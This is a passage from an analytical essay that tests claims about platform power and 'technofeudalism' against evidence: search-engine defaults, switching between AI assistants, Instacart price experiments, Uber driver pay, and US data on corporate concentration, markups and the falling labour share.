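*Models V. Markets*, a critique of the American search judgment, argues that user inertia explains behaviour poorly across search and AI answer services. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues partly supports this, since removing inertia alone barely affected Google users. Default settings mattered mostly because they kept people from trying anything else. That counts against the remedy Judge Mehta chose, which left Google free to pay for its default position and made it share data. Allcott and colleagues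 estimate, more tentatively, that giving Bing all of Google's click data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share sharply but reduce the average user's satisfaction by the equivalent of 73 dollars a year, because many would be stuck with a search engine they dislike. Starting people on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points with almost no loss to users.

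### Leaving friends behind

Search engines are easy to leave because people don't use them to keep up with friends. For a 2020 study, Allcott and other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user wanted about 100 dollars to do this, many times what the median Chrome user wanted for changing search engine. Afterwards, the people who had stayed off Facebook reported being somewhat happier. They also used it about a fifth less than before, so some of their attachment had been habit, which the month away weakened.

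Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors studied how other people's use of social media makes it harder to leave. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was about 59 dollars for TikTok and 47 for Instagram. When asked about a case in which other students at their university would leave too, the students were on average willing to pay for this to happen, about 28 dollars for TikTok and 10 for Instagram.

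This study is the best evidence for Varoufakis's view that users keep one another on a platform. Many of the students used TikTok because others did, and wished that nobody used it. But this kind of trap doesn't depend on software that changes people's desires. People also had reason to choose the telephone network that others used, until AT&T agreed to connect its rivals' customers. The study also covered students, whose social lives overlap more than most people's.

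### Changing AI assistants

Varoufakis thinks AI will make it much harder for users to leave. In his ZNetwork essay he imagines an assistant that remembers everything its user has said for years and becomes indispensable. Switching to a competitor would then be "closer to a heart-wrenching divorce" than to finding another shop.

So far people change assistants easily. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent regularly used different ones for different tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent and Claude for only 7 per cent, though Claude was the main tool for a third of coding. Zou works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in how people use these assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey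 of 170 active users, found that they used an average of 2.83 assistants and that only 17.6 per cent used just one. It counted any use, whereas Zou counted the main tool for each task, which explains at least some of the difference between the two surveys.

Market shares have moved quickly too. ChatGPT's share of global users fell below half for the first time in March 2026 and was 46.4 per cent by the end of May, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. Between February and July, the share of American users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points, while Gemini's rose by 6.8, according to YouGov data in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*.

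The clearest episode came in late February 2026, when millions of people moved towards Claude in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that Anthropic's active users rose sharply, but OpenAI's stayed about level. Either many of the protesters also kept using ChatGPT, or new users replaced those who left. The totals don't show which.

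Memory, the feature that worries Varoufakis, already keeps some people from switching assistants. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for hobbies because it knew about their passion for birds, and "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that stored memories make it harder to change assistants and favour the leading companies, but less so if users have a right to take their data with them. Some transfers are already possible without a law. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports that people can move their chat histories and prompts to Claude. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making that easy, while a company that is already ahead has less reason to let users take their memories elsewhere.

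People are also becoming more attached to AI assistants as a whole. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults how much money they would want in return for giving up all such tools for a month. The median rose from 3.40 dollars in July 2025 to 11.40 in March 2026. The mean rose from 98 to 124.50 dollars, and it is much higher than the median because a small number of people would want very large sums. This doesn't show that people are tied to any one company, since someone who values these tools highly might still switch between them often.

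The 2026 evidence goes against Varoufakis's prediction but does not refute it, because few people have years of memories stored with one assistant. A better test would be whether long-time users with extensive memories leave less often than others when a rival improves, and whether that difference shrinks when they can take their memories with them.

### The same groceries at five prices

Varoufakis cites grocery shopping through Instacart as a good example of how platforms do away with markets. He says its software tracks each customer's behaviour and prevents anyone from comparing prices, and that every major American retailer now copies the practice.

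Researchers could test some of this by having many people shop at once. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative describes such tests in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). It ran them in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. The researchers brought 437 volunteers together, mostly on video calls, and had them add the same 18 to 20 products from the same shop to their Instacart baskets. They repeated the test at five shops in four cities and avoided home delivery because it might have affected the prices. Of the volunteers, 193 supplied complete and correct screenshots.

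Nearly three quarters of the products had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. For products with more than one price, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the price of a whole basket varied by about 7 per cent.

But prices varied by group, not by individual. At a shop in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and each group saw identical prices. The researchers also checked whether age, race, sex, income or earlier use of Instacart predicted what a person paid, and found only small differences that could be due to chance. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to price tests at random. With 193 people across five shops, though, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation, and the volunteers were not typical of American shoppers.

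Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the differences could cost a family of four about 1,200 dollars a year, or 7 per cent of the 17,424 dollars that Instacart says such a family spends. A family would lose that much, compared with one that always saw the low prices, only if it always saw the high ones. If a family's group changes at random, most of the difference averages out.

Instacart replied that retailers set their own prices on its site, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's published prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be. Instacart was therefore setting the price of those products without Target's involvement. This supports Varoufakis's account better than the random tests do, although any reseller sets its own markup.

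On 22 December 2025 Instacart ended all its item price tests and promised that two families ordering the same things from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. It denied having used personal data or shopping behaviour. Consumer Reports notes that the decision followed a reported investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and a proposal for a federal law against some individualised pricing. Shops can still vary prices between branches, and brands can still pay for promotions. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts, so personalised pricing could continue through discounts.

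Instacart claimed that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent, which suggests that such testing is useful but not revolutionary. Charging people different prices is also much older than platforms. Fixed price tags became normal only a little more than a century ago, and shopkeepers in the early decades of industrial capitalism haggled with each customer. But a haggling customer knows that the price is negotiable and can argue, while Instacart told retailers that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment.

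### What Uber pays its drivers

In Britain Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20 and later 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues collected the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that supports gig workers, and used data protection law, which entitles people in Britain to a copy of the data a company holds on them.

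Uber drivers' hourly pay fell after dynamic pricing was introduced, but the size of the fall depends on what counts as work. A British employment tribunal decided that drivers are working whenever they have the app on and are ready to accept a trip. On that definition, pay adjusted for inflation fell about 14 per cent, from 22.20 pounds an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to 19.06 in the year after. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger and carrying one. On its definition, pay fell 3 per cent, from 37.01 to 35.91 pounds. These figures are before deducting drivers' own costs, such as fuel.

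Most of the fall in drivers' earnings therefore came from longer waits between trips. Like a putting-out merchant, Uber pays by the piece, so extra drivers cost it nothing while they wait. But waits could have grown because more drivers joined, as drivers in the study complained. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from such changes. The OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025) goes further than the British data allow when it says the algorithm directly caused lower earnings.

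Uber's share of the fare is a clearer case, because a change in the formula affects it immediately. Uber says correctly that it kept 25 per cent on average both before and after the change. But its median share rose to 29 per cent, and it took a larger share of expensive trips and more than half of some fares. If Uber takes 15 per cent of a 10-pound fare and 35 per cent of a 40-pound fare, the average rate is still 25 per cent, but it receives 15.50 of the 50 pounds that passengers paid, or 31 per cent. In the records, the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38 per cent, from 8.47 to 11.70 pounds. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figure comes from the pandemic years, and neither figure deducts Uber's other costs.

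According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognise the figures, that its average share had been stable for several years, and that drivers see the pay for a trip before they accept it. Uber's claims about the figures and its share are hard to assess without its own data. Its claim about upfront pay is compatible with the study, because seeing the pay in advance helps a driver decide about one trip but doesn't show what the passenger paid or what another driver would get.

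### Does each driver have a separate rate?

Varoufakis makes the stronger claim that Uber treats each driver differently. He says it offers reluctant drivers more until they depend on the app, and then cuts their rates. The British records contain some evidence that drivers' hourly earnings diverged. Of the 114 who drove throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, though the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Hours and experience did not explain the difference.

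However, drivers can earn different amounts under the same rules. Cody Cook and co-authors, some of whom had links to Uber, studied more than a million American Uber drivers and found that men earned about 7 per cent more per hour than women, although the same pay formula applied to both. Differences in where they drove, how experienced they were and how fast they drove accounted for the gap.

Another part of the British study is evidence against large personal differences. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as its length and the time of day. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, so what drivers had learned about good times and places was now of little use. But a model trained on 2023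 trips scored 0.89 on those from 2024. If Uber paid two drivers very differently for the same trip, facts about the trip could hardly predict pay so well. The test could still miss differences of a few per cent, because long trips pay so much more than short ones that a small personal adjustment would barely affect the score.

The sample is also small compared with Uber's 100,000 British drivers, and people who ask an advocacy group to obtain their data may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. A direct test would compare the offers two drivers in the same place receive for the same trip at the same moment.

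The evidence on nurses is weaker. Varoufakis repeats Doctorow's claim that ShiftKey and ShiftMed, apps through which American nurses find shifts, offer lower rates when a nurse's rent or credit card payment is almost due. Katie Wells, who also worked on the Instacart study, and Funda Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants for a 2024 Roosevelt Institute report on such apps. Interviews can show that nurses find their pay unpredictable, but a nurse cannot see whether an app has looked at her debts, and American federal law gives her no general right to her data like the one the British drivers used. The claim may be true, but confirming it would require the companies' own records.

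Workers elsewhere describe similar uncertainty. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, published accounts from almost a dozen people on variable pay, who compared their work to gambling. Uber replied that drivers choose it for its flexibility, and some research supports this. Keith Chen, formerly Uber's head of economic research, and co-authors estimated in 2019 that American drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's flexible hours as they would have from a less flexible arrangement. Their data came from before Uber separated pay from fares, so the estimate reveals little about how the gain has been divided since. It does suggest that many drivers would rather have a say in the rules than a fixed shift.

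### From users to the sellers who need them

Each of these studies covers a small part of the economy. Uber's British drivers are about 0.3 per cent of the country's workers, Instacart said that ten retailers took part in its tests, and the search experiment compared two search engines on American computers. Even proof that Uber sets pay separately for each driver would not show how most people earn their living.

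The studies also cover users and workers, but Varoufakis's argument about rent depends more on the firms that sell through platforms. Nobody has paid a random sample of Amazon sellers to leave the platform for a few months and measured the effect on their sales.

The search experiment still helps to explain how sellers can be dependent on Google even when users could easily leave. Suppose the lamp maker wants to reach its customers without paying Google, and each of them would switch to Bing for two weeks for 3.20 dollars. Only one in 200 people who see its advertisement buys a lamp, so it would have to pay 200 people a total of 640 dollars to make one sale with a surplus of 20 dollars. Google can therefore charge the lamp maker a high price as long as users stay, even if most of them would leave for a few dollars.

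## Concentration, markups and the share going to workers

National statistics cover far more of the economy than any study of search engines or drivers, and some began long before platforms existed. Economists who study the power of large companies rely mainly on three measures. Concentration is the share of assets, sales or profits that the largest firms hold. A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. The labour share is the percentage of output or income that workers receive as wages and benefits.

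### A century of concentration

The longest record of concentration comes from American tax returns, which Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* to cover 1918 to 2018. The largest 1 per cent of corporations owned 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by 2018. The share owned by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent over the same period. Sales and profits also became more concentrated, though the records for those cover shorter periods.

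The tax authority keeps individual returns secret but has long published tables that group corporations by size. Suppose there are 1,000 corporations, with 4 in the top size band, holding 400 million dollars of assets in total, and 20 in the next band, holding 500 million. The largest 1 per cent is 10 corporations, the 4 in the top band plus the biggest 6 of the next 20. If the 20 were equal in size, those 6 would own 150 million, but as the biggest they must own more. Kwon and colleagues estimated how much more by fitting a Pareto curve, which describes groups where a few members are far larger than the rest, separately to each band. They got almost the same results with a different curve, and when they simply added up the top bands.

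The top 1 per cent's share can also change just because the number of firms does. If 1,000 tiny workshops open in an economy of 1,000 firms, the top 1 per cent grows from 10 corporations to 20 and its share rises, although no large company has grown. To rule this out, the researchers compared the top 1 per cent with the top 10 per cent and tracked a fixed number of large firms. Both checks showed the same upward trend.

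Concentration rose at different times in different industries. In manufacturing and mining it rose most before the 1970s. The hundred largest manufacturers owned about 20 per cent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50 per cent by the 1970s. In services, retail and wholesale trade, concentration rose most from the 1970s on, starting some twenty years before Amazon was founded in 1994.

This history supports Morozov's case for continuity, because platforms cannot have started a trend that was already under way when Lenin wrote about it. Kwon and colleagues list Lenin and Marx among those who expected the trend. They also cite a 1929 report from the National Bureau of Economic Research, according to which every generation thinks it is "on the verge of a new economic era".

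However, the figures would leave out much of what Staab describes. If ten lamp makers come to depend on one marketplace, they still appear in the tax tables as ten independent firms. A share of 97 per cent also has almost no room to rise, so it would barely change if concentration among the largest firms increased sharply.

Kwon and colleagues warn that concentration does not measure market power. If a national chain opens a shop in each of two towns that had only one grocer, it may soon sell more than half of all groceries. National concentration would then have risen, even though shoppers in each town would have two shops to choose from instead of one. Other researchers have found that concentration in particular products or places can fall as large companies spread into more markets.

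Profitability is another reason for caution. Profit as a percentage of sales shows no upward trend over the century, as it should if size had steadily increased companies' power to overcharge. It collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined gradually until the 1980s and has risen slightly since. The long decline after the 1940s roughly fits Brenner's account of falling profits. The average could still hide a transfer of profit from producers, such as lamp makers, to a marketplace.

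### What companies charge above cost

Kwon and colleagues consider markups a better guide to market power. A markup is a product's price divided by the cost of making one more unit, so if one more lamp costs 80 in materials and wages and sells for 100, the markup is 1.25. Companies seldom publish the cost of one more unit, so economists have to estimate it. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger made the best-known estimate in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), using the accounts of publicly traded American companies.

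Suppose a company has sales of 100 and spends 70 on production. If it spends 1 per cent more, or 0.70, and its output rises by 0.85 per cent, 1 per cent of extra output would cost 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. That extra output sells for 1.00, about 1.21 times its cost, and this ratio is the markup. If production costs later fall to 53 for every 100 of sales, the same calculation gives 1.60. De Loecker and his co-authors found that average markups rose from about 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median company's markup hardly changed. The average rose because the highest markups went up and companies with high markups gained sales.

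A high markup does not always mean a high profit. If the lamp maker spends 2,000 on a new design and then sells 100 lamps for 20 more than each costs to make, it only breaks even. Software companies have unusually high development costs and can make another copy for almost nothing, so they need high markups to break even.

The economist James Traina objected that companies now spend more on marketing and management and less on production. If the company in the example used to spend 70 on production and 15 on everything else, and now spends 53 and 32, its total costs are still 85. De Loecker's method shows a large rise in its markup, but the company earns no more than before. When Traina included the other costs, he found that markups had risen much less.

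Traina's point matters for platforms because a company may record marketplace fees and online advertising as selling expenses. If the calculation ignores the fee of 15, the lamp maker still appears to have a markup of 1.25, although it keeps only 5 of the 20. Some of the apparent rise in sellers' market power could therefore reflect payments to Google or Amazon, but it could equally reflect spending on the sellers' own sales staff.

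In 2021 Steve Bond and co-authors raised a more technical objection. The 0.85 should describe physical output, but company accounts usually record only money. A company with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so 1 per cent more lamps brings in less than 1 per cent more money. A company maximising profit expands until the last dollar it spends brings in exactly one dollar. If it spends 70 for every 100 of sales, then spending 1 per cent more, or 0.70, raises sales by 0.70, or 0.7 per cent. An economist using sales data would therefore put 0.70 in the formula instead of 0.85 and get 0.70 × 100/70, or 1, whatever the true markup. This casts more doubt on the level of De Loecker's estimates than on their increase, which comes mainly from the fall in production costs as a share of sales.

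Some newer studies estimate markups from the prices and quantities of particular goods instead of company accounts. Hendrik Döpper and co-authors estimated that markups across more than 100 categories of consumer products sold in American shops rose by about 30 per cent between 2006 and 2019. Most of the increase came from falling costs that companies did not pass on to shoppers, who had become less sensitive to price. In the American car market, however, Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu found that markups fell between 1980 and 2018.

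Markups therefore seem to have risen in much of the economy, though not everywhere, and the size of the rise is disputed. This offers little support for the idea that platforms caused a break with earlier capitalism, because on De Loecker's figures the rise began around 1980 and reached most industries. Food and toiletry producers that cut costs without cutting prices are doing what Baran and Sweezy described in 1966.

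### Superstar firms

Concentration can lower the labour share even if no company changes how it pays its staff. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and co-authors explain how. Suppose one firm pays its workers 70 per cent of its output and another pays 40 per cent. If the first produces 80 per cent of total output and the second 20 per cent, the overall labour share is

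0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 per cent.

If customers move to the second firm until the split is 60 to 40, the labour share becomes

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 per cent.

The overall share going to workers has fallen by six points, although each firm still pays the same proportion as before. The second firm may even pay higher wages than the first, since its workers may produce more.

Large firms tend to pay workers a smaller share of their output, partly because they can spread the cost of some jobs over more sales. If a firm pays its accountants and designers a total of 30 whatever its size, and pays its other workers 40 per cent of its output, its labour share is 70 per cent when its output is 100 and 43 per cent when its output is 1,000.

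Autor and his co-authors tested the idea on American census data for 1982 to 2012. The labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, mainly because sales shifted to firms with a lower labour share. It barely fell at the average firm. They suggested that competition had become tougher because customers could compare prices more easily and switched to the most efficient producers. If so, superstar firms are a sign of ordinary capitalism, in which firms with lower costs win customers.

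Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent (2021) found a similar shift in American manufacturing but doubted that the leading factories were lasting superstars. Between 1967 and 2012, the labour share in manufacturing fell from 61 to 41 per cent, although it rose by about three points at the typical factory. The factories that lowered the average were highly productive and could charge somewhat higher prices than their competitors, but their labour shares usually recovered after five to eight years.

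Amazon and Google look more durable than these factories, and their low cost of serving an additional customer fits the superstar account well. But the account applies equally when customers move to Walmart or to an efficient steel mill. Evidence for a new stage would have to show that companies now grow because they control access to buyers, not mainly because they produce more cheaply.

### The lowest labour share on record

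Workers' share of American output fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low was 52.8 per cent, in the second quarter. The share averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s and 61.7 per cent in the 1990s, according to Scheid's *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (2026).

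The labour share can fall while workers' pay is rising. If a worker produces 50 an hour and earns 30, the share is 60 per cent. If output then rises to 55 and pay to 31.50, the share falls to 57 per cent. Something like this happened over the year to the third quarter of 2026, when output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent and hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7 per cent.

The series covers private business outside farming, which produces about 76 per cent of American gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Nobody records how much of self-employed people's income is pay and how much is profit, so the bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees. An Uber driver who makes 20 dollars an hour therefore counts as earning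 the much higher average of all employees in the sector. If Uber cut the driver's pay, the estimate of workers' income would stay the same, so the official labour share is a poor guide to how platforms treat self-employed workers.

News reports use several other figures, which differ mainly in what they count as workers' income and what they divide it by.

| Measure | Workers' income | Divided by | Result |
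|---|---|---|---|
| Official labour share | Pay and benefits, with an estimate for the self-employed | Output of private business outside farming | 52.7%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Employee compensation | Pay and benefits of employees only | Income of the whole economy | 51.0% in the first quarter, 49.6% in the third |
| Wages and salaries | Pay of employees without benefits | Income of the whole economy | 42.0%, first quarter |
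| Groundwork Collaborative's figure | Described as "workers' wages" | National income | 54.7%, second quarter |

The figure of about 51 per cent, given in Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind*, is employee compensation in the first quarter as a share of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in producing the country's output. Common Dreams reports the Groundwork Collaborative figure. National income normally leaves out depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so the same compensation is a larger share of national income than of gross domestic income.

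The 54.1 per cent figure is the official first estimate for the first quarter of 2026, which the bureau later revised to 53.7. That 0.4-point revision is four times the difference between the published second- and third-quarter figures, so the latest quarterly fall means little. The fall over several decades is far too large for revisions to explain.

Employee compensation fell from a peak of 58.4 per cent of US gross domestic income in 1970 to 51.9 per cent in 2024, according to the government's annual figures in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) says that workers are on track to receive less than half of the economy's income in 2026 for the first time since records began in 1929, but the FRED series puts the share at 49.5 per cent in 1929 itself. That year is also a misleading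 benchmark because many more Americans then worked for themselves on farms or in shops, and their income did not count as employee compensation.

The decline in workers' share amounts to about 12,000 dollars a year for the average American, according to a calculation by the news site Axios reported in Fortune (2026). The calculation assumes that the economy would have grown just as much if workers had kept their old share.

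### Why the share has fallen

Some of the decline comes from changes in accounting. Suppose a dentist's practice has 500 left after paying for materials. The dentist pays her staff 200 and herself a salary of 300, so the labour share is 100 per cent. If she turns the practice into a corporation, pays herself 100 and takes the other 200 as profit, the labour share drops to 60 per cent, although nobody's work or total income has changed. American tax law has encouraged owners to do this. The bureau's estimate for the self-employed doesn't cover this profit, because the practice is now a corporation.

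The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to such changes, according to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* Most of the missing pay is in professional services, finance and health care, where owners often do much of the work. An earlier study by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the fall up to that time to the way the bureau estimates self-employed income. The two estimates concern different measures and periods, so they cannot be added together, but a substantial fall remains to be explained.

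Long (2026) makes a different objection in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, that some of the income that did not go to wages and salaries went to homeowners and the government. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent, while rental income, which includes the rent homeowners in effect pay themselves, rose by 92 per cent and taxes on production by 87 per cent. The point about housing applies to workers' share of the whole economy's income, but not to the official labour share, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

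Long's figures also show that corporate profits after tax rose by 113 per cent. She plays this down because dividends and interest rose by only 52 per cent, while companies kept most of the extra profit for investment and research. But that profit still belongs to the shareholders, and under the definition of capitalism, firms must reinvest their profits. On this evidence, American companies have not turned into landlords who consume their rents. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), profits then rose by another 384 billion dollars in the second quarter and 206 billion in the third, at annual rates.

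Trade helps to explain the fall in the labour share after 2000. Companies moved labour-intensive work abroad, notably to China, and kept better-paid design jobs and the profits at home. Elsby and his co-authors found that the labour share had fallen most in the industries most exposed to imports. But trade is a less convincing explanation for the decline since the pandemic. Richard Audoly, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Scheid that the share appears to be coming down "across all industries", and many services compete little with imports.

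Weaker trade unions are another common explanation. Harry Holzer, a labour economist, told Fortune that automation and globalisation had benefited owners more than workers while collective bargaining declined. Union membership in the American private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about 6 per cent. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) proposed a way to distinguish this cause from monopoly. A company with more power over its customers raises prices and produces less, so inflation and unemployment should tend to be high. A company with more power over its workers can lower its costs and hire more people. American inflation and unemployment were both low before the pandemic, which supports the bargaining-power explanation. The timing fits less well, because union membership fell for decades while the share of income going to employees stayed roughly level, at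 57.2 per cent in 1979 and 56.6 per cent in 2000.

Automation can lower workers' share of income directly. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo think of production as a series of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, output per worker rises, but the income from that task now goes to the machine's owner. New kinds of work can raise workers' share again, and in their view there was less new work after the 1980s than before. This long process began with industrial robots and office software.

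Artificial intelligence arrived too late to have caused most of the decline in the share of income going to employees. The share fell from a peak of 58.4 per cent in 1970 to 51.7 per cent in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By late 2026 it was 49.6 per cent, so about three quarters of the fall had happened by 2022. But AI cannot be ruled out as a cause of the more recent fall. The share hardly moved between 2022 and 2024, then dropped by more than two points during a boom in AI investment.

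Economists disagree about the cause of that last drop. James Knightley of the bank ING told Scheid that AI had raised productivity and allowed many firms to delay or reduce hiring. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I don't think there's a floor'* that Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon thinks most of the productivity gains came before the AI boom, from ordinary automation, investment and caution about hiring. Daco thinks AI has so far brought only more concentration. Inflation has also played a part. In the second quarter of 2026, prices rose faster than pay, and real hourly compensation fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent, though wages may partly catch up.

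The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that the latest fall followed a similar pattern to those of the 2000s. This weakens the case for a new cause, although the study came out in June and could not include the further drop in the second and third quarters.

The return on companies' capital helps separate these explanations. If companies had simply bought more machines, owners would receive a larger share of income, but each dollar of capital should earn no more than before, and probably less. JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli says in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the return on capital outside the financial sector has been unusually high since the pandemic. This suggests that companies gained through greater market power, cheaper labour or better technology. However, reported capital often omits valuable software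 and brands, which makes the return look higher than it is.

A high return also counts against Varoufakis's prediction that returns will sink towards zero for both ordinary firms and platforms. Feroli's figure combines the two, so while it is rising or staying high, returns can't be sinking for both. Varoufakis could reply that platforms are earning more while their customers earn less, but the figure does not show how the return is divided between them.

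### The same platforms, different countries

If platforms were the main reason for the falling labour share, it should also have fallen in other countries where people use Google and Amazon. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found a decline in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. Much of the global fall came before smartphones, and they attributed about half of the total to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led companies to replace workers with machines.

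Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) questioned whether the labour share had declined generally. After excluding housing and treating the self-employed the same way in every country, they found that it had fallen sharply in the United States, with no comparable fall across the other advanced economies. The International Labour Organization, using a different method and a wider set of countries, estimated in 2024 that workers' share of world income had fallen by about 1.6 percentage points in twenty years.

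The contrast with Europe suggests that American laws and institutions matter more than the technology, since Europeans use the same platforms. But the comparison is imperfect, because the profits of American platforms do not necessarily appear in the countries where their users live. When a French shop buys an advertisement from Google, much of the profit may be recorded in Ireland or the United States. In 2015 Irish GDP jumped by about a quarter, largely because a few multinational companies moved intellectual property there. Irish workers' share of GDP dropped as a result, although little had changed in Irish workplaces.

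Large firms have also grown in other countries. Yueran Ma, Mengdi Zhang and Kaspar Zimmermann found in similar long-run records for several market economies that the biggest companies' share of sales and profits rose over the past century, while their share of jobs was more stable. De Loecker and Eeckhout estimated that average markups across 134 countries rose from about 1.1 in 1980 to 1.6 in 2016, though this estimate also relies on company accounts. A century-long rise in several countries supports Morozov's case more than it supports a theory about Silicon Valley.

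### Why the labour share is not a measure of surplus value

In the lamp example, surplus value was the 20 left after materials and wages. Even if one accepts the Marxist theory, the national figure of 52.7 per cent does not mean that American workers receive that share of what they produce and owners take the rest as surplus.

Suppose a country's output is 100. Companies need 15 of this to replace worn-out equipment. Production workers receive 30, sales and office staff 15, and senior executives 10. The remaining 30 is profit, interest and rent. The labour share is 30 + 15 + 10, or 55 per cent.

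A Marxist who thinks that only production workers create value would first subtract the 15 that replaces equipment, because it is not new value, leaving 85. Production workers receive 30 of this, so the surplus is 55. The rate of surplus value is the surplus divided by these workers' wages, 55/30, or 183 per cent. The pay of sales staff and executives comes out of the surplus. If companies hire more sales staff and pay them another 10 out of profit, the labour share rises from 55 to 65 per cent, but the rate of surplus value stays at 183 per cent.

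The result depends on who counts as productive, which Marxists dispute. If the sales and office staff also create value, 45 of the 85 goes to productive workers, the surplus is 40 and the rate is 89 per cent. Anwar Shaikh and Ahmet Tonak used a strict definition of productive labour in *Measuring the Wealth of Nations* (1994) and estimated that the American rate of surplus value rose between 1948 and 1989. Employees' share of domestic income also rose over those years, from 52.5 to 56.4 per cent. The two measures can therefore rise together, although this looks contradictory.

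Surplus can also cross borders. If workers in China assemble a phone for an American company, Marxists would say that part of the company's profit is surplus from Chinese labour. That profit raises American income without adding to American wages, so the American labour share falls even if American employers treat their own workers as before.

The labour share also does not measure how owners divide the surplus among themselves, which is the main subject of the dispute over technofeudalism. When the lamp maker sells directly, it adds 50 to the value of its materials and pays 30 in wages, so its labour share is 60 per cent. When it pays the marketplace 15, statisticians treat the fee as the purchase of a service, so the value the lamp maker adds falls to 35 and its labour share rises to 86 per cent. Leaving aside the marketplace's own costs, the two companies together still add 50 and pay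 30 in wages, so their combined labour share is 60 per cent.

Platform rents could therefore grow enormously while the national labour share stayed the same, and the labour share could fall in an economy without platforms. A lower share is equally consistent with a new stage in which owners have more power over workers and with Morozov's view that capital has always sought such power. To test Durand's claim that levies may overtake exploitation, economists would need to know how much firms pay platforms. Input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, come closest to showing this, but they would count the lamp maker's 15 as one payment, without separating the cost of the service from the rent.

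## What AI companies' investment and ownership show

National statistics combine a platform's rents with payments for its services, but the accounts of individual companies show what they spend, what they sell and who owns them. AI companies are the most useful to examine because Morozov and Durand both cite these companies' spending as evidence, and Varoufakis has forecast how they will have to earn their money.

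### How large the spending is

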